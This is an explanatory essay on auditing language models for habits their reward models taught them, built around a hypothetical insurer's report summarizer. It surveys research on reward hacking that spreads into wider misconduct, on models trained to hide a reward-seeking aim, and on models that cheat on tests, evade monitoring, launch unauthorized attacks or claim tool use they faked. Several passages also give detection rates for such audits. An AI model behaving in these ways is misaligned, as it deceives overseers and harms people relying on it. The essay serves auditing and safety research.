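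Scores for different reports aren't comparable, so each summary can only be compared with others of the same report. Many reports can't be used because none of their summaries contains the phrase. If 1% of summaries contain it and the insurer sampled 16 per report, only about 15% of reports have at least one summary with it.

Developers can look for such patterns in preference data before training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that uses a model's internal activity to suggest which concepts separate preferred responses from rejected ones, so developers can decide which of those concepts the model should learn. The method found undesirable signals in existing datasets and reduced unintended learning from them.

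### When no reward explains the habit

Tracing can fail even when the developer has complete records. In 2026, Anthropic investigated a cybersecurity exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by mistake and uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model kept generating reasons to conclude that the real internet was a simulation, and Anthropic wanted to know where this biased reasoning came from.

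Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training runs for milder versions of the behaviour. A classifier flagged 3.4% of episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training. Since the rate hadn't risen, Anthropic concluded that its training environments probably weren't rewarding the behaviour directly. It found no single root cause.

Comparing rewards on the same task gives stronger evidence than observing that a behaviour's rate doesn't rise, because a few environments could reward the behaviour while the rest discourage it. Anthropic did find one concentrated pattern, in which Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the setting was simulated. This happened in about 0.025% of episodes, mostly in a subset of computer-use tasks. Flaws in some of these tasks had made the intended solution unavailable.

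A retraining experiment was more informative. Anthropic took a checkpoint from the middle of Mythos 5's training and trained it further with a wider set of environments that teach appropriate boundaries. Some of these give the model an impossible task and reward it only for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher is worse, biased reasoning averaged about 5.2 at the checkpoint and 2.8 after the extra training, compared with 4.1 for the released model. A missing reward was therefore probably part of the cause, and searching the existing rewards could not have revealed it.

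Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these environments and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within normal variation between runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers removing the environments a mistake. As with GPT-4o, the developer followed the clear preference of people who had tried the model despite a weak warning.

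### Cheating that spreads beyond the rewarded task

A habit can spread beyond the task where the model learned it. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025) trained models on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. Models that learned to cheat then misbehaved in unrelated tests. Safety training on chat prompts seemed to fix this in chat tests, but the misconduct persisted in agentic tasks, where a model acts through tools. An auditor who traces a habit to a reward should therefore check for its effects in every setting where people will use the model, including those unlike the original task.

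The result is hard to verify because outsiders lack Anthropic's models and training environments. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce it with four open models, two from Olmo 3 and two from OpenAI's gpt-oss. They built programming tasks with three known ways to cheat. In one version, the prompt described the cheats and told the model not to use them. In another, the model learned about the cheats from roughly 70,000 synthetic documents before reinforcement learning.

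All four models, two Olmo and two gpt-oss, learned to cheat in the first version under most of the KL penalties tested. Only the Olmo models did in the second. The wider misconduct was much less consistent. In two runs of the smaller Olmo model trained on the documents, overall rates of misaligned behaviour were 12.8% and 10.0%, and one test, "Frame Colleague", accounted for most of the increase.

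Control runs make it harder to attribute the misconduct to reward. Golechha and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with the cheats disabled, and the smaller Olmo model still drifted slightly towards misconduct. The larger Olmo model did show a significant increase over its control. But the synthetic documents had already increased misconduct in that model and in the larger gpt-oss model before either was rewarded for cheating. An auditor who didn't test the models at that stage would have attributed the whole increase to the reward.

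Golechha and colleagues also found that a model sometimes tried to solve the problem honestly in its written reasoning and then submitted a cheat. This happened more often with a high KL penalty. The auditor should therefore count cheats in the submitted code, because a search of the reasoning will miss some of them.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, a later Anthropic paper, describes more serious misconduct in a model trained on 80 production environments that the researchers knew to be hackable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring, though the researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage. In Anthropic's simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did. The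 misbehaving models were trained on environments chosen for their flaws, so the results show the possible effects of frequent cheating rather than the usual effects of ordinary training.

Ordinary training appears to encourage some cheating. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that all the frontier models it tested exploited flawed task specifications, and that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased the rate. On the other hand, OpenAI reports evidence that rewarding beneficial traits in one domain, such as health, can improve a model's behaviour in others.

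### Habits that nobody noticed

Published investigations overrepresent habits that are easy to notice, and they can't show how many others a developer missed. People complained about GPT-4o's flattery within days, and a script can count an odd word like "goblin". The insurer's summarizer, however, could leave out a surveyor's doubts for years without producing a strange sentence. The investigations also come from the companies whose training was at fault, and OpenAI's two accounts omit the scores and reward weights that outsiders would need to repeat the analysis.

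Developers can look for unfamiliar habits without waiting for complaints. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user message and had an unreleased model write the next response. An automated audit then searched those responses for new kinds of misbehaviour. In a retrospective test on GPT-5.1, the audit would have found "calculator hacking" before release. The model was using its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web.

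Calculator hacking is one fairly common habit, so finding it is limited evidence that the audit would find others. The method also underestimated calculator hacking in a later model, GPT-5.4. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the rate after release was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

The insurer can do something similar by running last year's reports through a new summarizer and comparing its summaries with the old ones. The test should use the same software that claims handlers use. If that software splits long reports into sections and the test doesn't, the test could miss an omission that happens every day.

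## Auditing a finished model for what its evaluator taught it

An outside auditor may receive the insurer's summarizer without the reward model, the training records or the starting model. Counting how often the summarizer writes "on balance" is much less useful without an earlier rate to compare it with. The auditor can still uncover habits one at a time through testing, but the tests don't identify what rewarded those habits or which others the same reward produced. To find out how much of this information an auditor can recover, researchers have planted a known property in a model and challenged people or AI agents to find it.

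### A model trained to please reward models

Several later studies reuse a model from Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The researchers made up 52 biases that reward models might have, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, even in omelettes. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on model-written documents that presented all 52 as fact, then trained it to act on 47 of them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues audited the same model in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They report that the documents describe a fictitious Oxford study, and that some of the biases are harmful, such as an aversion to recommending that users see a doctor.

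The five biases left out of the second stage test whether the model learned a general aim or only 47 separate habits. The only link between the biases is the documents' claim that reward models favor them all, so practising 47 shouldn't by itself lead the model to exploit the other five. The model did exploit biases it had never practised, which Anthropic takes as evidence that it was pursuing high reward-model scores.

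At first, the model readily admitted this aim, so the researchers trained it to hide its reasons, partly by teaching it that reward models penalize such admissions. When someone asked why it had put chocolate in a sushi recipe, it replied vaguely that chocolate adds depth of flavor. Less direct approaches revealed a little more. The model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors began its answer for it with a hidden planning note, it sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models.

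### The blind game

Four teams investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. Three of them could also search a representative sample of the training data. After an open-ended investigation, every team learned one of the 52 behaviours. They then had to explain its root cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause.

The three teams with training data succeeded, and the team without it failed. Each successful team made its breakthrough by finding the small set of documents about reward-model biases. It could then get the full list by reading the documents or by asking the model what it knew about such biases. The best-performing team found the documents after one researcher had worked for 90 minutes.

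Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. Even if data access made no difference, there was a one-in-four chance that the only team to fail would be the one without it. Real training data also may not contain a few documents that explain everything. The insurer's summarizer, for instance, was never trained on a document saying that its reward model favors "on balance".

### What the sparse autoencoder added

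The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that splits a network's activity into features that a person can try to name. If $h$ is the list of numbers that represents the activity at one token, the SAE approximates it as

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

where each $d_i$ is a fixed direction and $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, which is zero for almost all features. To name a feature, researchers read the passages where its strength is greatest.

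The team gave the model a sentence describing the assistant as an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then looked through the active features. The passages for one feature came from the documents about reward-model biases. Given the same sentence, a semantic search, which ranks training documents by similarity of meaning, found the relevant documents just as well, although the feature had looked like a way to extract hidden knowledge from the model.

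The SAE did better than data search when the audit started from a habit of the model. Searching the training data for a chocolate omelette recipe returns only more recipes. But while the model was writing such a recipe, its active features included some for reward-model biases as well as those for cooking. The researchers switched these bias features on and off and found that they were partly responsible for the chocolate. An SAE can therefore lead an auditor from an odd output to a possible cause without the auditor having to guess what to search for, as data search requires.

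### The open replication

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and released its weights and training data. They began with the same documents but replaced the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with DPO. For each prompt, they sampled several responses, counted how many applicable biases each one exploited, and paired the two highest-scoring responses with the two lowest. They trained on 46 of the 52 biases and held out five. The remaining bias was apparently the penalty for admitting flaws in training, which they used to teach concealment.

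DPO made the model exploit both the trained and the held-out biases more often. This is evidence of a general aim, because the documents alone can't explain an increase that came after the model had finished training on them. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring responses generalized worse.

The replication was also harder to question. The original study tried two ways of sampling text outside the assistant's usual role. One asked the model to write the user's next message, which revealed information about reward-model biases in 1.2% of samples. The other had it complete a third-person passage about an assistant with strange behaviours, which revealed such information in 11.4%. In the replication, both rates fell to nearly zero after the concealment training, so an auditor can't assume that a questioning technique that worked on one model will work on another.

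Sheshadri and colleagues used a public sparse autoencoder (SAE) for Llama that had never trained on the documents, and examined the 20 features most active just before the model's responses. One was active on the documents and wherever the model exploited a bias, for example by adding a country's population in brackets, using needless decimal places or recommending a film. However, in the original Llama this feature mostly responds to technical text such as chemistry terms. The researchers also already knew the biases and used prompts from their own training set, and they say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know the biases.

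### Auditing without the training data

AI agents can play the game many times, unlike people, who can't play again once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gave an agent chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools. On its own, the agent solved the game 13% of the time. It often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had also used the game to develop the agent, so both figures may be too high.

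Those agents relied heavily on the training data, which an outside auditor often won't have. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a different tool could do without it. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two networks that start as copies of the audited model. The first turns the activity $h$ at one token into a written explanation $z$, and the second tries to reconstruct $h$ from the explanation alone. Training minimizes the average error

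$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

where AR is the second network. An explanation that omits important information about $h$ makes the reconstruction worse, so training favors informative explanations. They can still contain invented details.

In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the explanations for that response and found the phrase "known reward model biases" or a similar one. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that agents with the NLA identified the cause in 12% of runs without any training data, while those with only conversation or SAE tools almost never did. If an auditor ran 20 such agents and the runs were independent, there would be a 92% chance of at least one correct report. But about 18 of the 20 reports would be wrong, and the auditor would have to work out which to believe.

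The conditions also favored the NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it on the layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. When they tried a later layer, the explanations mentioned individual biases but not reward models. They also changed the grading rules to credit evidence from inside the model, which the earlier rules had undervalued. The compute required is another obstacle, since training an NLA for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

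The SAE in these tests was trained only on generic text and didn't reliably help. It revealed features for particular biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. This fits an earlier finding that agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the planted documents and failed with one not trained on them. So the fast win in the human game probably depended on access to the training data, even though the winning tool examined the model's internal activity.

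Access to more data can make an audit worse, however. Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which included the planted documents, did better than agents that could search all the data. The agents with all the data assumed that the problem came from later training stages and mostly searched there. An auditor of the insurer's summarizer could make the same mistake by searching only the reward model's comparisons and skipping the summaries that the clarity filter selected.

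### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

An auditing tool that works on one model may be suited only to the way that model was trained. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 behaviours such as flattery, deferring to mistaken users and inventing citations. They planted each behaviour in some models with documents describing it and in others with conversations demonstrating it. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods.

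An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model and control the system prompt. At the end of each run it made ten predictions, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | Chat | 30.9% |
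| Sampling outside the usual chat format, with the agent writing the prompts | Control of the text format | 34.5–35.0% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with a second model writing the prompts | Control of the text format | 51.6% |
| Having the model write user messages, with a second model writing the prompts | Control of the text format | 53.2% |
| Plain text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | Control of the text format | 58.0% |
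| Adjusting the model's activity to make it more honest | Weights | 22.3% |

The best tools worked without access to the model's weights, though they required more than a chat interface. Their success also depended on the agent having help using them. When the agent had to write its own prompts for plain text completion, it didn't use the tool at all in two-thirds of runs. When a second model generated many varied prompts, success rose by more than 20 percentage points.

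The agents often failed to reach a correct answer even when they had good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) revealed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. In other runs, models adjusted for honesty admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents wasted time investigating them.

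Evaluators often teach models to defer to mistaken users, so the result for that habit matters most here. The agent found it in only 17 of 64 runs with chat alone, but in 41 with Petri's longer conversations, even though Petri made the agent slightly worse overall. An auditor who suspects sycophancy should therefore hold long conversations with the model rather than rely on the tool with the best average.

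These success rates also don't measure false alarms. A run with one correct prediction and nine wrong ones counts as a success, so with a 58% success rate, as few as 6% of the predictions might be right. Some of the others may describe real quirks that Llama already had, but the auditor would have to check them all.

#### Training a model to describe itself

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in about 600 copies of Llama, then trained a single LoRA add-on that made each copy describe its own behaviour. When they attached the same add-on to the AuditBench models, the agent succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. Since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for plain text completion, the add-on's real advantage may be very small.

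Shenoy and colleagues also applied the add-on to the open replication. Over 100 general questions, the model's answers disclosed 16 of the 52 biases, compared with two without the add-on. None described the model as trying to get high reward-model scores. The add-on was trained on copies that each had one behaviour, which may be why the answers described individual habits but not their common cause.

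The method normally requires a copy of the model from before the suspect training. An auditor with only the finished model would have to build the add-on from that model, which already has the unknown habit. Shenoy and colleagues simulated this for two behaviours. The share of responses that described the behaviour correctly fell from 22–26% to 8–10%, compared with zero without the add-on. Even a weak signal could be useful to an auditor who can ask hundreds of questions, provided that false reports are rarer or less consistent than correct ones.

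### Are planted habits easier to find?

A common objection to these studies is that planted behaviours differ from those that ordinary training produces, so success rates on them may not carry over. There is good reason to expect planted behaviours to be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's activity, whereas ordinary training might spread a habit more widely. The reward-model sycophant had also been trained on text explaining its own behaviour. If the insurer's reward model gives confident summaries an extra 0.3 points, the summarizer learns to sound confident without being trained on any text about the bonus, so there may be no document or SAE feature about reward models for an auditor to find.

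The AuditBench results support this concern. Across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confession, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on those models. Demonstrations are closer to what a model gets from an evaluator, so the lower figure may be a better guide to the insurer's case.

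But planted behaviours can also be harder to find, because researchers train the models to hide them. The insurer's engineers didn't train the summarizer to hide anything, but that may make its habits only slightly easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues report that before being trained not to confess, models that had learned from documents confessed in about 51% of tests, while models that had learned from demonstrations confessed in only about 9%. Asking the summarizer about its habits probably wouldn't reveal much, even if nobody had taught it to hide them.

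Researchers can answer the objection more directly by auditing behaviours that nobody planted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA explanations showed the model treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it switched languages. The researchers followed this lead to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. They could confirm the problem because the developer had access to the data.

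Such discoveries don't show how much an audit misses, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's habits. Researchers who plant behaviours in a model know how many they planted, so they can calculate a detection rate. Anthropic's red-teaming agent, for example, found seven of ten planted behaviours. It also found some unplanned ones in Claude 4, but those can't give a detection rate.

A few audits also include harmless models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs had no training in concealment, which made them easier to catch. An auditor who wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

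#### Testing how easily a habit returns

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, offer a test that works on both kinds of habit. They fine-tune a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but update only a random fraction $p$ of the trainable parameters. They then compute

$$R(p)=\frac{\text{behaviour score after training a fraction } p}{\text{behaviour score after training all of them}}$$

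A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should need fewer parameters to show it everywhere, so its $R(p)$ should be higher at small $p$.

They tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't. Only a large automated search had found prompts that trigger these false claims, and the researchers' own test prompts didn't trigger them. With 5% of the parameters trainable, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the search had looked for but not found. The test also separated seven AuditBench models from an ordinary Qwen model, even though the training examples were only related to the hidden behaviours. But the researchers had chosen models that showed their behaviour clearly, so the seven-out-of-seven result isn't an estimate of the detection rate.

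The right fraction of parameters to train is hard to know in advance. In one comparison, Google's Gemma needed training on 15–25% of its parameters to show its known tendency towards distressed replies as strongly as with full training, while in another comparison 5% was enough. Training too many parameters teaches the behaviour to every model, and training too few teaches it to none. Kane and colleagues also haven't compared their method with other tools in a realistic audit.

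The insurer's auditor could use this test without the reward model or the original training data. The auditor would write a few hundred summaries that plainly leave out a surveyor's doubts, then fine-tune the summarizer and a similar model on them at several values of $p$. If the summarizer learns to omit the doubts with far fewer parameters than the similar model, it may already have been leaving them out in some kinds of report, or it may just be quicker to learn any new style of summary. To check, the auditor should repeat the test with an omission that the reward model had no reason to favor, such as the building's age.

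## Deciding where to point an audit

Running every test described so far would take the insurer months, so the auditor has to choose. The table compares five possible targets. The resource figures are rough guesses for a project of the insurer's size, except for the chip time, which comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues.

| Target | Flaws it can reveal | Flaws it can't reveal | Access needed | Rough cost |
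|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable output | Obvious flaws, frequent habits, and errors if there is ground truth | Which reward caused a habit; anything on untried inputs | The model and the source reports | Minutes to read a summary, three hours to check it against a long report |
| Evaluator | Bonuses for traits that someone thinks to test | Whether the model learned them; habits from data filters or the critic | A way to score chosen texts | A day for a handful of traits |
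| Evaluator's training data | Wrong labels, and traits that always accompany quality | What the evaluator learned from them or inherited from its base model | The comparisons, including discarded ones | A week, plus new labels for a few hundred pairs |
| Output after fresh optimization | Weaknesses that a policy can find without anyone naming them | Habits from earlier stages, and exploits that appear only late in a full run | The evaluator, the starting model and the training code | Two days for best-of-64, up to a full training run for more |
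| Finished model's internals | Hidden habits, and sometimes a lead to their cause | Most habits, on present success rates | The weights, and preferably the training data | Weeks of specialist work; a day and a half on 16 high-end chips for one tool |

### The output or the evaluator

Auditors have good reason to spend the whole budget on the output. Claims handlers read only the summaries, so a bonus in the reward model does no harm if the summarizer never learned to earn it. A summary can also omit a roof defect for reasons unrelated to the reward model, such as a data filter or the software that splits up long reports. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that results from querying a system are sure to match how it behaves in practice. That is true of the queries the auditor tries, but it didn't help with Olmo 3, whose sycophancy appeared only when someone objected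 to an answer.

The case for the evaluator is that it's cheaper to test. In the made-up scores for "on balance", inserting the phrase changed the score by amounts with a standard deviation of about 0.25. To detect a bonus of 0.07 at that spread, the auditor needs

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 0.25^2}{0.07^2} = 100$$

edited pairs. At β = 0.1, a bonus of that size doubles the phrase's frequency from 1% to 2%, and detecting the doubling itself takes 2,300 summaries from each of two models.

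Developers also reuse evaluators. If next year's summarizer trains on the same reward model, the auditor will already know about the bonus, but not whether it will affect the new summarizer. Lamparth and colleagues proved that a reward's effect can depend on the starting model. Work on the output is also partly reusable. Once a surveyor has listed the important defects in a report, the insurer can check any number of summarizers against that list, as long as it keeps the report out of their training data.

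It is better to test the evaluator first and use the results to design the output check. Suppose the most serious doubt comes after page 40 in 15% of reports, and the summarizer omits 23% of those late doubts but only 3% of earlier ones. In a random sample of 60 reports, the auditor would expect about four omissions, which is hard to distinguish from the three expected at an acceptable rate of 5%. An auditor who knows that the reward model received only the first 40 pages can pick 60 reports with late doubts and expect about 14 omissions.

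Testing the evaluator also shortens the list of habits to count. Testing 200 phrases for a doubling from 1% takes about 6,000 summaries per model, but testing three suspects takes about 3,100. A sensible order of work is therefore:

1. List the evaluators and the information each one had.
2. Ask someone who hasn't seen the list to read 50 random outputs and the 20 that scored highest.
3. Use paired edits to test the evaluator for the traits that the list and the reading suggest.
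4. Optimize afresh against the evaluator, starting with best-of-64.
5. Check the finished model's outputs against ground truth, both where the earlier results predict trouble and elsewhere.
6. If the evaluator rewards something harmful, look for the cause in its training data.
7. Examine the model's internals if a serious habit still has no explanation.

The main objection to this order is that early findings can narrow the search too much. Anthropic's auditing agents often made this mistake, and a person who has just found a bonus for confidence may look for little else, so the reader in step 2 works without the list. Editing existing outputs also can't reveal a strategy that none of them use, such as the refusals that Liu and colleagues' policies learned.

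The order also depends on having time for every step. An auditor with only three days should go straight to the ground-truth checks, since a clean result from the evaluator can't justify a release. If the policy is a decision tree with seven tests, the auditor should read it first. Putting internals last is a judgment about today's tools, since the best ones in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests didn't need the model's weights.

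### Auditing the insurer's summarizer

Suppose the insurer follows this order before shipping its summarizer. The numbers in this example are made up. Before the work starts, the insurer and the auditor agree on when to stop the release. Surveyors will check 60 summaries of reports whose most serious doubt comes after page 40, and 60 of reports where it comes earlier. If more than three summaries in either group omit that doubt, the summarizer won't ship.

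| Step | Work | Made-up result | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the evaluators | One day of interviews | The reward model received only the first 40 pages | None yet, but it determines which reports to check |
| Read summaries without the list | One day | No obvious flaws in 70 summaries | A serious flaw shared by the top-scoring summaries would stop it |
| Paired edits | One day | Deleting a doubt raises the score by 0.3 | None until someone checks the summaries |
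| Best-of-64 on the 60 late-doubt reports | Two days and 30 surveyor-hours | Random drafts omit the doubt in 6 reports, chosen drafts in 17 | None, but it makes a failure likely |
| Check against full reports | 360 surveyor-hours to list defects, 30 to check summaries | 2 omissions in the early group, 14 in the late group | Stops it |

Fourteen omissions in 60 put the true rate for such reports between 14% and 35%, so bad luck can't explain the failure. The rule applies whatever caused the omissions, because a claims handler who misses a bad roof is no better off if a data filter caused the omission.

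The insurer does need to know the cause to fix the problem. The starting model omitted the doubt in 6 of the 60 random drafts, and a rise from 6 to 14 could just about be chance. The rise from 6 to 17 under best-of-64 is much harder to explain by chance. Best-of-64 doesn't use a critic, so this rise shows that selection by the reward model is enough to produce the omissions. The critic may have added to them during training, which the insurer could test with a rerun at λ = 1.

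The paired edits suggest that an engineer who extended the training run to improve the average score could make the omissions much more common. If β is 0.1 and other things are equal, a bonus of 0.3 multiplies the odds of an omission by about 20 at the optimum, which would raise the rate from 10% to 69%. The finished summarizer's rate is only 23%, so training probably stopped well short of the optimum.

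At this point, examining the reward model's training data is worth a week of work. If the surveyors tended to pick summaries without doubts, the insurer needs new comparisons from people who have read the whole report. If they didn't, the bonus may come from the base model, since all five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalized hedging. Either way, the reward model should receive the whole report, because it can't otherwise distinguish a justified doubt from an evasive one.

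After retraining, the auditor repeats the paired edits and the check against the full reports. The second check takes only 30 surveyor-hours because the lists of defects already exist. The auditor should also measure length, confidence and sycophancy again, in case correcting one problem has introduced another.

A pass would still leave a lot unknown. A summarizer that omits 10% of late doubts has a 14% chance of passing in that group. If it fails only on a type of building that makes up 1% of reports, a random sample of 60 has a 55% chance of containing none. The surveyors' lists may omit the same things the surveyors overlooked in their earlier choices, and habits that nobody thought of won't have been counted. If the insurer releases the summarizer anyway, it can keep sending a few summaries a week to surveyors and give claims handlers an easy way to open the full report.

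### Access for outside auditors

An auditor on the insurer's staff can ask the engineers for the reward model, but an outside auditor gets only what the developer agrees to share. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main kinds of access. The last column applies them to the summarizer:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows |
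|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | Reading, counting and checking summaries |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Measuring how likely the model is to write a doubt or leave it out |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning | Interpretability tools and Kane and colleagues' fine-tuning test |
| Outside-the-box | Code, data, training methods and internal test results | Listing the evaluators and tracing habits to rewards |

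Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too weak for a rigorous audit. A model has far too many possible inputs to test, and the auditor can't study a component such as an output filter separately. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The model's own explanations aren't a reliable substitute for access to its internals.

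One paper uses political sycophancy to show what white-box access could add. Black-box tests can only collect examples in which the model doesn't pander to the user's politics. It would be stronger evidence against sycophancy if a classifier couldn't tell from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal. The logic is sound, but a capable model will almost always represent what a user has just told it, so the test would rarely provide that evidence.

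The case for outside-the-box access, such as access to training data, is especially relevant to finding an evaluator's flaws because training details can show an auditor where to look. For example, if the people who supplied the training data were unrepresentative, the auditor can test for the biases that group is likely to have. The data also helps the auditor trace a problem to one of the developer's decisions. The blind auditing game, in which only the teams with training data succeeded, weakly supports the case for this access.

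Not everyone accepts that black-box audits are inadequate. mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by someone who does such audits for a living, says the paper was written by academics about work that mostly happens outside academia. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that it works with any kind of model and avoids some of the risks of stronger access. It leaves open when an auditor needs more. For a habit that came from a reward, that depends on the purpose of the audit. With black-box access and the source reports, an auditor can show that the summarizer omits doubts, but not why it does.

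#### Why developers limit access

Developers worry that auditors could leak their models or trade secrets, and that a leak could make a model easier to misuse. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers also have less respectable reasons to resist audits. An audit might expose poor performance or careless risk management, which could damage a company's reputation or create legal liability. They also cite a claim Google made while lobbying the European Union in 2021, that testing inputs and outputs would always be a better check on performance than access to source code. They call the claim unsubstantiated.

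The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, accepts in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments can add expertise and build confidence in a developer's safety claims, but maintains that they complement a company's internal safety processes rather than replace them. This is partly right for the audits described here, because the developer's staff can test a reward model before training, while an outside auditor usually arrives afterwards.

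Casper and colleagues think developers can manage the risk of leaks. An auditor could run white-box tests through an interface that never releases the weights, or develop the tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one. For fuller access, the auditor could work at the developer's offices under a confidentiality agreement. They compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. They also argue that employees may be a greater leak risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from each other. The interfaces still need work, since some combinations of internal values would let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

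#### Access to the evaluator

These categories describe access to the model under audit, but the evaluator is usually a separate model. The paper counts methods, code and data as outside-the-box information but doesn't mention reward models or judges. An outside auditor could therefore receive the summarizer's weights and still be unable to score a summary with the evaluator.

Black-box access to the evaluator would be enough for many of the tests in the order of work. The insurer could set up a service that takes a report and a summary and returns the reward model's score. The auditor could use it to run paired edits, and also best-of-64 if they could sample from the starting model. The service would reveal less than the weights would, but someone with enough scores could train an imitation of the reward model, so the insurer might limit queries. The auditor should rescore a few hundred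 summaries from the training logs to confirm that the service uses the reward model that trained the summarizer.

#### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent proposal, defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), this level resembles the limited outside testing that AI companies already use. At AAL-2, auditors need more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

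Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically and organizationally infeasible for now. They want auditors to have access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff, with more access at higher levels of assurance. "Training processes" could include reward models, but the executive summary doesn't mention them, so an auditor would be wise to ask for them explicitly.

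They also propose that an audit's conclusions should lapse when its key assumptions stop being true. For the insurer, the conclusions should lapse with any new reward model, starting model or β.

### What the laws require

Illinois has gone furthest among US states. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Auditors get access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, but the developer can require them to read the materials on site and can restrict note-taking.

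The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's section on safety frameworks, which are developers' published plans for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A sycophantic chatbot or an unreported roof defect would normally fall outside that definition. The act doesn't mention reward models, judges or training data.

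The act could still reach some evaluators indirectly. Developers must comply with their own frameworks, so if a developer promised in its framework to test its reward models, the auditor would have a reason to check. The framework must also cover risks from using frontier models internally, which could include using a large language model to judge another model's outputs. A reward model that outputs only a number probably wouldn't count as a frontier model, because the definition requires a model "designed for generality of output". These are interpretations of the act that no court or regulator has tested.

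Outsiders may not learn much from the audits. Developers publish the reports with redactions, and according to DLA Piper (2026), no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy. The act requires developers to keep the full report for as long as they deploy the model, plus five years, but it doesn't require them to keep the reward model after training.

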